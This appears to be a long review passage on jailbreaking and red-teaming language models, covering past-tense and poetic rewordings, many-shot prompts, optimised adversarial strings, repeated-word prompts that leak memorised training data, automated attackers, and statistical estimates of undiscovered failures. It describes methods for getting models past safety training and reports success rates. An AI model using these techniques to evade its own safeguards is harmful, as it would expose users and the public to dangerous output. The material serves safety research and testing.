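A model may process a request correctly and still fail to refuse it because of its style. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested this by rewriting 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did things in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when given up to 20 rewordings of each.

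That result depended heavily on the failure detector. The success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 73% with a set of fixed rules and 65% with a judge based on Llama 3. The rules also counted 13% of the direct requests as successes. The effect is large with every detector, but the differences between detectors are bigger than many of the differences between models that such studies report.

Mismatched generalisation explains the past-tense result well if most safety training examples are requests in the present tense. But rewriting the requests in the future tense worked less well, even though future-tense examples should also be rare. The models may have learned to treat questions about history as harmless. If so, they learned a wrong rule from safety training, in addition to seeing too few past-tense examples.

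Verse had only a small effect in the 2023 comparison, where an attack using poems succeeded on about 12% of requests for both GPT-4 and Claude. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They used a program to turn 1,200 harmful requests into poems and sent them to 25 models, including the leading commercial ones of the time. The average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. Twenty poems written by hand averaged 62%, but the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to whether any particular model is vulnerable.

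Asking for a different style of answer can also affect whether a model complies with harmful requests. Markovic (2026), in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that researchers at UNSW Sydney told models to answer like a very drunk person texting. Given 100 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 21% and Mistral with 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without the rates for the same models when they aren't told to sound drunk.

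The same researchers had a proper baseline for their privacy test. They gave GPT-4 stories in which someone had shared a secret and asked whether a character should pass it on. GPT-4 approved in 6% of cases normally and in 54% when told to act drunk. Fine-tuning on real drunken messages raised the rate to 75%. Few privacy testers would think to try such an instruction. One limitation is that the models in the experiment were old by 2026.

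### Very long prompts

The length of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real request at the end. The attack failed with five conversations but worked consistently with 256 on several kinds of harmful request. A tester who tried only a few conversations would have missed the problem, as would one who tried only a few repeats of Dropbox's phrases.

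The researchers found that the attack's success rises predictably with the number of examples in the prompt. If P is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, −log P is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so each doubling of n raises P by a predictable amount. Models learn harmless tasks from examples in much the same way, which suggests that the attack uses a normal and useful ability. The attack is therefore mostly a case of competing objectives, because continuing the pattern conflicts with refusing.

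More safety training raised the starting value of −log P but left the exponent α largely unchanged, so a longer prompt could make up for it. If training doubled the starting value, an attacker would need 2^(1/α) times as many examples for the same result, or four times as many when α = 0.5. Models that accept very long inputs have plenty of room for the extra examples.

### Strings that mean nothing to a reader

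A program can also search for text that makes a model comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request undisguised and added a string of tokens after it. Their search method was similar to the one Ko and colleagues later used, but it looked for strings that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, rather than strings that raised its uncertainty. The resulting strings look like scraps of code, punctuation and broken words.

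The program needs access to a model's weights, but the strings it found on open models also worked on closed ones. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded. The researchers could try several strings for each request.

| Model | Direct request | With optimised strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

No person would come up with these strings, but the request beside them is completely explicit. A red team would have known to make that request but would have had no way to get an answer.

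In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of search for other goals, such as making a model reveal its hidden instructions or write an extremely long answer. Some of the resulting prompts were entirely meaningless to a reader, like the repeated-word prompts. Many of the strings relied on pieces of programming code or glitch tokens, and the researchers recommended removing glitch tokens from vocabularies for security reasons.

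Both parts of Wei and colleagues' theory could explain why the strings work. The search finds strings that make the model likely to begin with an agreeable opening, and its tendency to continue from that opening then conflicts with its training to refuse. The strings also look unlike anything in a safety dataset. Because either explanation fits after the fact, the strings do little to test the theory.

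### One change to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters, showed a clear contrast between direct and altered requests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced the model in October 2026 and had deliberately reduced its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, an organisation that stress-tests AI safeguards, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and with up to 99.4% under one altered condition, which was the same for every request. The results were published on 9 November in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*.

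The higher figure is the best result, so the average may be lower. Even so, a developer that tested only direct requests could have asked hundreds of questions and concluded that the model was safe.

FAR.AI reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It warns in *Security Stress Test* that even people with little skill could reuse a single attack string, unchanged, across many requests. FAR.AI also notes that developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

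Some models do far better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. The two stronger models could still have weaknesses that these attacks missed, but the result shows that not every odd change of format will defeat every model.

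Researchers seldom publish such negative results on their own, because a strange prompt that gets a sensible answer gives them little to write about. The published attacks are therefore a selected sample of the strange prompts people have tried. They show that many kinds of unusual input have worked on some model, but not what share of unusual inputs would work on a given one. Researchers also often repeat an attack with random variations, which raises the reported success rate further.

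### Whether the explanation covers divergence

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a harmful request by sending a modified version of it. The repeated-word attack has no underlying harmful request. The user asks ChatGPT to write a word such as "poem" forever, and safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. Carrying on with the task serves both helpfulness and safety, so competing objectives in the original sense cannot explain why the model stops repeating the word.

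Mismatched generalisation is a better explanation if it covers all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, rather than safety training alone. That training uses ordinary conversations, which look nothing like a long run of one token. Given such an input, the model could revert to continuing text as it did before that training. This would fit the Opus 5 reports and the fine-tuning experiments, in which a little extra training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 release memorised text again.

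A Base64 attack relies on the model's ability to decode the request, which GPT-4 does before giving a coherent answer. Failures caused by repeated words and glitch tokens start instead with something the model cannot do. Repetition disrupts the way a model handles its input, as Yona and colleagues showed in LLaMA 2, and a glitch token causes errors because the model never learned what it stands for. A developer could therefore teach a model to refuse in every language and cipher it understands without fixing either problem.

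The theory would therefore have been a poor guide to finding the repeated-word prompt. Testers who follow it list what a model can do and check whether its safety training covers each ability, which leads them to ciphers, languages and writing styles. They would probably not have listed repeating a word, since every model can do it.

The scoring could also have hidden the failure. Wei and colleagues labelled an answer "unclear" if it was neither a refusal nor on topic. They gave this label to 62% of GPT-4's answers to ROT13 requests, and would have given it to a page of copied training text too.

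## Studies of how people and automated tools search for failures

The theory of Wei and colleagues suggests testing ciphers and rare languages, but testers don't necessarily work from a theory. Looking at what people try when asked to break a model is a more direct way to examine the claim about intuition. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compiled an unusually full record in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collecting 38,961 attacks on models built by their company, Anthropic.

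### What paid testers tried

The red team had 324 people, all in the United States. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied 307 of them, who earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly", be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each conversation to one topic, and included some example topics. At every turn the tester saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

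Reviewers labelled 1,000 of these attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing (such as lying) and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues also found a cluster of 916 attacks, or 2.4% of the full collection, that asked for personal information. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks in the collection, so it mostly reflects the habits of a small group.

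None of the testers asked for a harmful program, although the models had trained partly on Python code. The collection also lacks role-play attacks, which Anthropic's own staff found informally to work. When they told one model to enter "4chan mode", after a web forum known for offensive posts, it complied. The collection's testers therefore concentrated on topics rather than personas, which a red team today would probably try first.

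The way workers were paid may have narrowed the range of attacks they tried. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. Ganguli and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more if they finish tasks faster, which could explain the reuse. The instructions may also have narrowed the range, since they asked for harmful speech and one topic at a time. The researchers did not test either explanation by varying the pay or the instructions.

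Some of the concentration also comes from the method of analysis. Nearly all the reviewers' labels were topics, and the map that revealed the clusters placed conversations with similar meanings close together. Neither the labels nor the map would have shown clearly whether testers had varied the form of their prompts.

### What enthusiasts tried

People who attack models for fun seem to search more widely. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack models, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for amusement.

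Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many are intuitive, such as personas, invented worlds and flattery. Others are much stranger, such as using Base64, tables of numbers, end-of-text markers and the glitch token "davidjl". One interviewee predicted that attackers would eventually abandon English for precise instructions that confuse models in unforeseeable ways. Another compared the work to alchemy, in which people try things to see what works.

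Repeating a word is not among the 35 techniques, but this group came close to that kind of input months before anyone reported it. The interviews are therefore evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people can think only of disguised harmful requests. Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided counting how often people used each technique, so the stranger ones may have been rare, and one persona prompt might have accounted for most of the attacks.

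The enthusiasts also copied one another. One interviewee described a core of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who shared ideas, and a professional red team had built its tools from what such people posted. A group of 28 people who share ideas will explore less than the same number working separately.

The comparison can't show whether unpaid curiosity produces a wider search than piecework, because the two groups also differed in expertise, in how researchers chose them and in the models they attacked.

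### A language model as the tester

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the human testers with a program. They tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They gave a second copy of Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and it continued the list. They collected half a million different questions this way, sent them to the chatbot and used a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) to identify offensive replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

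They then tried to raise that rate. One method put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, chosen with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. Another method trained the question-writing model on questions that had drawn offensive replies.

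The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model each time the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The best version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It repeatedly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew an offensive reply.

This collapse follows from the goal of maximising the average score. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a model scores highest by never using the second. Researchers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model's way of writing. As in the training of InstructGPT, the ideal probability π(x) of a prompt x is then proportional to π₀(x) exp(R/β), where π₀(x) is its probability under the original model and R is the score of the target's reply. With β = 0.001, a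 value used in later work, a prompt that scores 0.01 more than another with the same π₀ becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely.

In an older collection of attacks by paid testers, 36% of the opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first half-million questions Gopher generated. People apparently tend to provoke a model with text that already looks bad. Perez and colleagues also list 100 phrases that often appeared in offensive replies to the automated questions, and 37 of them never occurred in the human collection. This is weaker evidence that the two sets differ, because the human collection was far smaller.

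### Rewards for novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding prompts that differed from earlier ones. They measured the difference with the field's two usual measures of diversity.

The first measure, Self-BLEU, compares wording. It scores each prompt in a set by how many of its short runs of words also appear in the others. A score near 1 means heavy overlap, and diversity is 1 minus the average score. The second measure compares meaning, using an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b, which is a·b / (|a||b|). Diversity is again 1 minus the average similarity.

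The new objective adds a reward for novelty on each measure and a third term, −λ log π(x), which rewards randomness. The third term alone improved diversity of meaning only slightly and diversity of wording not at all, although in theory it should make a large difference. Combined with the existing penalty, weighted by β, it makes the ideal π(x) proportional to π₀(x)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(R/(β+λ)). At the chosen value of λ = 0.01, this reduces the advantage of the slightly better prompt from a factor of 22,000 to about 2.5. The novelty rewards accounted for most of the improvement in diversity, and all three terms together gave the most diverse prompts without reducing the share that succeeded.

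The researchers judged diversity by the same two measures they had rewarded, which makes that result less impressive. It still shows that a search can keep finding new successful prompts when it is rewarded for finding them.

When run against Dolly, a small open model, the search also sometimes produced unfinished sentences, though nobody had asked for them. Dolly continued these sentences instead of treating them as instructions. Hong and colleagues noticed this while reading the output and mention it in an appendix as a curiosity. It resembles the behaviour that users noticed in Claude Opus 5 when a message seemed unfinished.

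### A grid of risks and styles

Another way to force variety is to decide in advance what kinds of prompt to collect. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and kept the best prompt found so far for each of the 100 combinations.

At each step the program picks an existing prompt, such as one that uses role play to ask about planning a crime, and a different cell to fill, such as fraud with misspellings. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new risk and then for the new style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, another model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

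After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna, as judged by GPT-4. The similarity check kept the prompts varied. Without it, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts resemble each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program put near-copies of the same effective prompts into many cells. Both versions filled every cell, so a count of filled cells would not have shown this loss of variety.

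The method also showed the limits of testing a repair on a fixed set of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse prompts from 12 of these grids. On 300 prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded.

The number of failures the search finds depends greatly on the classifier used to count them. In a test on 100 specific harmful behaviours, the benchmark's own classifier labelled 8 of 1,000 prompts as successful, while another classifier, Llama Guard, labelled 66 as successful.

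### Separate goals, and a measure of tactics

A person has to choose the categories of such a grid. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model generate hundreds of varied goals, each with a test of success. For the goal of making a model urge the user to exercise daily, the test was the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to achieve whichever goal it received. Its reward was the probability that a judge would answer yes. For unsafe content, the reward was the average of that probability and the score from OpenAI's general content filter.

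Because the goals vary, the attacker can't achieve them all with one prompt. It did well on the usual measures of diversity, but when Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found that it relied on a few tactics. They therefore had it write a series of attacks for each goal, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded it for differing from those in style or tactics. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods and had a high success rate.

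When they read the attacks, they found a weakness in the measures. For example, suppose an ideal embedding model gives two prompts a similarity of 1 if they are about the same topic and 0 otherwise.

| Four prompts | Diversity of meaning | Forms tried |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, two about burglary and two about fraud | 0.67 | 1 |
| Plain questions about burglary, fraud, poison and hacking | 1.00 | 1 |
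| One question about burglary in plain English, Base64, Zulu and verse | 0.00 | 4 |

A red team that moved from the first set to the second would raise its score to the maximum without trying any unusual forms. The third set uses four forms but scores zero. Real embedding models can't reliably decode Base64, so the third set would get some credit from them, and more from Self-BLEU. But ordinary sentences can score very well on both measures, so maximising them does little to move a program away from ordinary language.

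### People against machines

Several studies have compared human and automated testers, and the automated ones usually do better. The most striking result, though it is among the weakest evidence, comes from Hong et al. Their automated method found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the chat version of Llama 2, while 16 colleagues, who had five minutes each and wrote 100 prompts in total, found none.

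The program had far more attempts. If it generated about 40,000 prompts, as in the paper's similar experiments, its success rate was 0.49%. People with the same rate would have a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts. Many of the 196 failures may also not be real failures. In one example, a user asks, "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?" and the model replies that a language model can't realistically become one. The classifier gave this confused answer a 94% probability of being toxic, though few people would call it toxic.

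*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared human and automated attempts at hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration, but people sometimes did better when a challenge needed creative reasoning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are hard to interpret. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the human average. A program may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person because each one takes so little effort.

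By 2026, automated attackers were considerably more capable. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, including several from the GPT-5 family. The model succeeded substantially more often on a collection of prompt-injection scenarios than the human red-teamers who had written the original attacks. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the model universally better than people. It also reports that the attacks were very diverse, but this judgment came from reading them, not from measuring their diversity.

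Other systems invent their own attack methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an agent that proposes new attacks and adds them to a library. The agent succeeded 78% of the time with only its own attacks and 75% with only attacks designed by people. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) builds an attacker from reusable skills that evolve, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses automated research to attack AI agents already in commercial use. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents an attacker that accepts new goals in plain language, so it isn't limited to the harms it was trained on.

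These results strongly suggest that automated tools can do more than repeat what people have thought of, but somebody still has to specify what the attack should achieve. A high success rate on specified goals is good evidence that a tool can find new ways to cause known failures, but it provides little information about failures that nobody has described.

### Whether these searches would have found the repeated word

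A search could have found ChatGPT's failure only if it could produce the prompt and recognise the result. The table gives a judgement on both conditions based on how the methods work, because none of these teams tested whether its method would find the failure.

| Search | Could it produce the prompt? | Would it notice copied text? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Ganguli and colleagues) | Yes, but the instructions pointed elsewhere | Unlikely, since testers judged harm by reading |
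| Enthusiasts (Inie and colleagues) | Yes, and they tried similar oddities | Only if someone looked the text up |
| Model-written questions (Perez and colleagues) | Rarely, as an ordinary question | Yes, in a separate check |
| Novelty rewards (Hong and colleagues) | Possibly, against a penalty for gibberish | No, the classifier looked for toxicity |
| Risk and style grid (Samvelyan and colleagues) | Only if someone added a suitable style | No, the judge looked for unsafe answers |
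| Separate goals (Beutel and colleagues) | Unlikely, since attacks start from a stated goal | No, the judge checked only that goal and general safety |

Perez and colleagues, the important exception, had access to Gopher's training data and searched it for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a reply. They found matches for 1,709 of the half million replies, and in 821 of those the copied words occurred only once in the training data. Thirteen words is about 17 tokens, well short of the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required, so some matches may be common phrases. Even so, automated red-teaming included a detector for copied text more than a year before anyone noticed the problem in ChatGPT.

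The same team showed that sensible questions can expose memorised personal details. They generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and the chatbot's replies contained 479 different numbers that were in its training data. Of all the numbers it gave, 72 appeared exactly once in that data, including real mobile numbers. Gopher had not been through the training that made ChatGPT reluctant to continue text, which may be why direct questions were enough to extract the numbers.

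The obstacles to finding the repeated-word prompt itself were mostly deliberate design choices. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions that real users might ask, and ruled out nonsensical strings. A request to repeat a word forever could meet those requirements, but a model listing questions to ask someone would seldom write one. Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards would have favoured the first long run of "poem", since nothing like it had come before. In their experiments with chat-style models, however, they subtracted the probability that a prompt was gibberish from the reward, and their detector counted strings of unrelated words as gibberish. It might well have treated a long run of one word the same way.

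Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest that future versions could discover new ones. Until then, the grid contains only the styles its designers thought of. Someone who already knew about the repeated-word attack could easily add "repeated words" as an eleventh style.

### Searches that ignore meaning

Several automated searches are not biased towards natural language, including the ones that produced optimised strings and entropy-raising prompts, so the limits of these methods do not apply to automation in general. Even random tokens made LLaMA 2 output memorised text. Dropbox's script, which joined random tokens and repeated them thousands of times, was close to fuzzing, in which software engineers feed a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watch for crashes. The repeated-word prompt is weak evidence that a red team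 using such tools will miss failures of this kind.

Researchers left these tools out for sensible reasons. Beutel and colleagues regard unnatural strings as useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness, but they wanted realistic attacks that developers could also use in training. That preference makes sense when the concern is that users will see offensive replies, but less so when the concern is private data, because someone trying to extract it will use any prompt that works.

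Testers without access to a model's weights cannot run gradient searches on it. Samvelyan and colleagues note that later methods can optimise strings without the weights, although small changes to such a string often stop it working. Testing with random tokens or fuzzing requires only the ability to send prompts.

A fuzzer will almost never produce a highly repetitive input by chance, so it needs an operation that copies part of the input many times. Dropbox included one because its engineers already knew that repetition mattered. The designer of a general fuzzer might include one without knowing this, because testers have long used very long inputs to break software.

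Detecting failures is harder because a model that has diverged usually goes on producing fluent text, whereas a program can easily notice a crash. Checking that text for copying requires the training data, as Perez and colleagues had, or a very large substitute. When the task is simple enough, code can check for divergence instead. For example, if a prompt asks for one word forever, a few lines of code can flag any output that contains something else. This check would have caught ChatGPT's divergence without any knowledge of memorisation, but someone would still have had to find out where the other words came from.

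## Statistical estimates of failures not yet seen

No search can try every prompt, but testers can use their results so far to estimate how much they have missed. In the simplest case, a model fails in an unknown share p of uses, and n independent tests drawn from the same kind of use find no failures. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. If the model failed more often than this, the tests would find no failures less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on p.

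After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million similar uses. Limiting the expected number to one would take 300 million clean tests. The bound also covers only how often the model fails, so it is the same whether the failures come from one flaw that users meet occasionally or a thousand flaws that hardly anyone meets. Estimating how many flaws remain requires results from a test that has found some.

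### Mark and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking N of them, releasing them, and later catching K fish, of which L have marks. If marked fish are as common in the second catch as in the lake, the lake holds NK/L fish. For example, if they mark 100 fish and later catch 100, of which 20 have marks, the estimate is 500.

The formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Suppose a lake holds 100 bold fish, each with a 50% chance of being netted in each catch, and 900 shy fish, each with a 5% chance. Each catch brings in about 95 fish, and about 27 of those in the second catch are marked, nearly all of them bold. The formula then gives an estimate of about 330 fish, although the lake holds 1,000.

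Nasr and colleagues rejected this method for memorised text because a model is much more likely to output some strings than others. For example, their two tests of GPT-Neo 6B found 5,010 and 2,417 memorised sequences, with 1,799 in common. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 6,730, which is about 1,100 more than the two tests found between them. The true total is probably higher, because both tests found text more easily when it had many copies in the training data.

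### The chance that the next find is new

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how likely the next find is to be new. It doesn't assume that every item is equally likely to be found. If there are N finds, including repeats, and N₁ items were found exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is N₁/N. The reasoning is that any of the N finds could have come last, and it would then have been new only if the same item appears nowhere else in the sample. This is true of N₁ of the finds.

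When Nasr and colleagues ran the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, about 93% of the distinct memorised strings appeared once, 4% appeared twice and 0.05% appeared ten times or more. The estimate is lower than 93% because it divides the number of strings that appeared once by the total number of finds, including repeats. Of every 10,000 distinct strings, 9,300 appeared once, 400 appeared twice and the other 300 appeared at least three times. That makes at least 11,000 finds, so the estimate is at most 85%. If nearly all of those 300 strings had appeared nine times, it would be about 73%. Either way, most of what the attack found next would have been new.

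*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for this kind of estimate that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, an estimate from N finds is within 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value. For 11,000 finds and γ = 5%, the margin is about five percentage points.

The guarantee holds only if the finds are independent and their source doesn't change. For ChatGPT, that means keeping the same model version, settings and mix of repeated words, since repeating "company" produced far more memorised text than repeating "know". The estimate also covers only text that the researchers could identify as copied using their corpus. It gives the probability that the next memorised string is new, not the probability that the next output contains one.

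The estimate also depends on what counts as the same item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to short units of text. Under a fine-grained rule that grouped units by shared words, nearly every unit formed its own class, and the estimated chance of finding something new stayed near 100%. A red team that counted each wording of a jailbreak as a separate failure would get a similar result and might never stop testing. If it counted underlying vulnerabilities instead, the estimate might fall quickly.

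### From the next find to the total

A thousand unseen strings or a billion could share the same total probability, so a high chance of finding a new string doesn't determine how many there are. To estimate the total number, Nasr and colleagues used a simulation that repeatedly draws the next find according to the Good–Turing probabilities and updates the counts as if that find were real.

For ChatGPT, this gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the researchers advise against using it. On GPT-Neo 6B, the simulation gave a good estimate only after they had extracted 500 million examples, and with fewer the estimate was always too low. They had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT, so they compared how quickly the two models produced new strings. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, ChatGPT would have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences,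 or about a gigabyte of text. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and the larger one assumes that ChatGPT behaves like GPT-Neo 6B, which OpenAI did not build.

Early results can rank models in the wrong order. The table shows what Nasr and colleagues found after generating a billion tokens from each of two open models.

| | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-Neo 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens that were copied | 0.453% | 0.220% |
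| Distinct memorised sequences found | 811,384 | 591,475 |
| Simulated lower bound on the total | 4.4 million | 3.6 million |

GPT-Neo had memorised more in total than Pythia, although Pythia seemed to have memorised more by every measure. Pythia's output began to repeat sooner, and after roughly 60 billion generated sequences its rate of new text was falling faster than GPT-Neo's. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo produced over 30 million distinct sequences, nearly ten times its simulated lower bound.

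Plotting new strings against all memorised strings found so far, instead of against all output, could have revealed this earlier, since GPT-Neo was ahead throughout on that plot. The difference matters for red teams because they usually compare models by how often an attack succeeds, and by that measure a model that often fails in the same way can look worse than one that fails rarely but in many ways.

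### Software bugs as species

In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the same idea to fuzzing, treating each kind of bug as a species and each random input as a catch. The share of inputs that exposed a kind of bug no other input exposed estimates the risk that the next input would expose a new kind, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that the result depends on whether a program or real users find the bugs. A bug counts as common in fuzzing if the input generator often triggers it, and in a user trial if many people encounter it. The formula is the same, but only the trial estimates what users will experience. For a language model, the estimate from a fuzzer could be low while the estimate from users is high, or the reverse.

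They describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate after 25 reports was 29.3%, slightly above the average true value of 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples, so a developer could not treat it as a guarantee.

Fixing a common, well-known bug can also make an estimate out of date, because everyone who used to get stuck there can go further and may meet bugs that nobody could have reported before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that bugs hidden behind another bug need no separate allowance, since only people who get past the first one can meet them, but this holds only while the first bug remains. They limit each estimate to the software in its current state, so a developer would need fresh samples after a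 repair. The same applies to a language model after new safety training or a new filter.

### When to stop testing an AI system

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to estimate unseen failures in AI systems, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. After each test, they estimate R, the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. Under their method, the developer stops testing once it can show, with a chosen level of confidence, that R is below a limit such as one in 1,000.

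Developers would naturally check such an estimate repeatedly and stop when it looked good. With an ordinary 95% bound this is a mistake, because the more often they check, the likelier they are to catch the bound at a moment when it is too low by luck. Li and colleagues avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets that R is below some value u. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − Z),

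where λ is the size of the bet and Z is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If R is really at least u, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum is at most one in 20. A gambler who does get that far has good evidence that R is below u, however often the developer looked.

When no test fails and λ is 1, the money grows to (1 + u)^n, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/n, the same as the simple bound. The full method averages over different bets and starting points, so that discoveries early in testing don't weaken the evidence from a long later period without any. When no test fails, this makes the bound somewhat wider than 3/n, but it lets testers stop at any time.

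Li and colleagues tried the method on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. It gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound, whether or not that bound was corrected for repeated checking. They also extended the method to cases where an AI judge labels some of the failures, or where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way.

The developer still has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues suggest, among other options, treating a failure as new if existing repairs wouldn't prevent it. Dropbox's two-token phrases were a new failure by that rule, because they got past OpenAI's filter for single tokens. If the category were "divergence", they wouldn't have counted as new, and the estimate of R would have been lower. Even a successful certificate with a limit of one in 1,000 allows up to 100,000 sessions with an unfamiliar failure among 100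 million.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that passes once may still have a small chance of failing, which a simple count of passes doesn't measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test and use the results to forecast how high it will be for the prompt most likely to fail in a much larger set.

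Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c n^(−k),

and fit the constants c and k to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 100,000 for 1,000 prompts. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by 5/6, so Q would be about one in 15,000 for 10,000 prompts and one in 3,000 for 100,000.

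Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating answers repeatedly. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

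The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts must have been very far off. A low forecast gives a developer false reassurance, and the new method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

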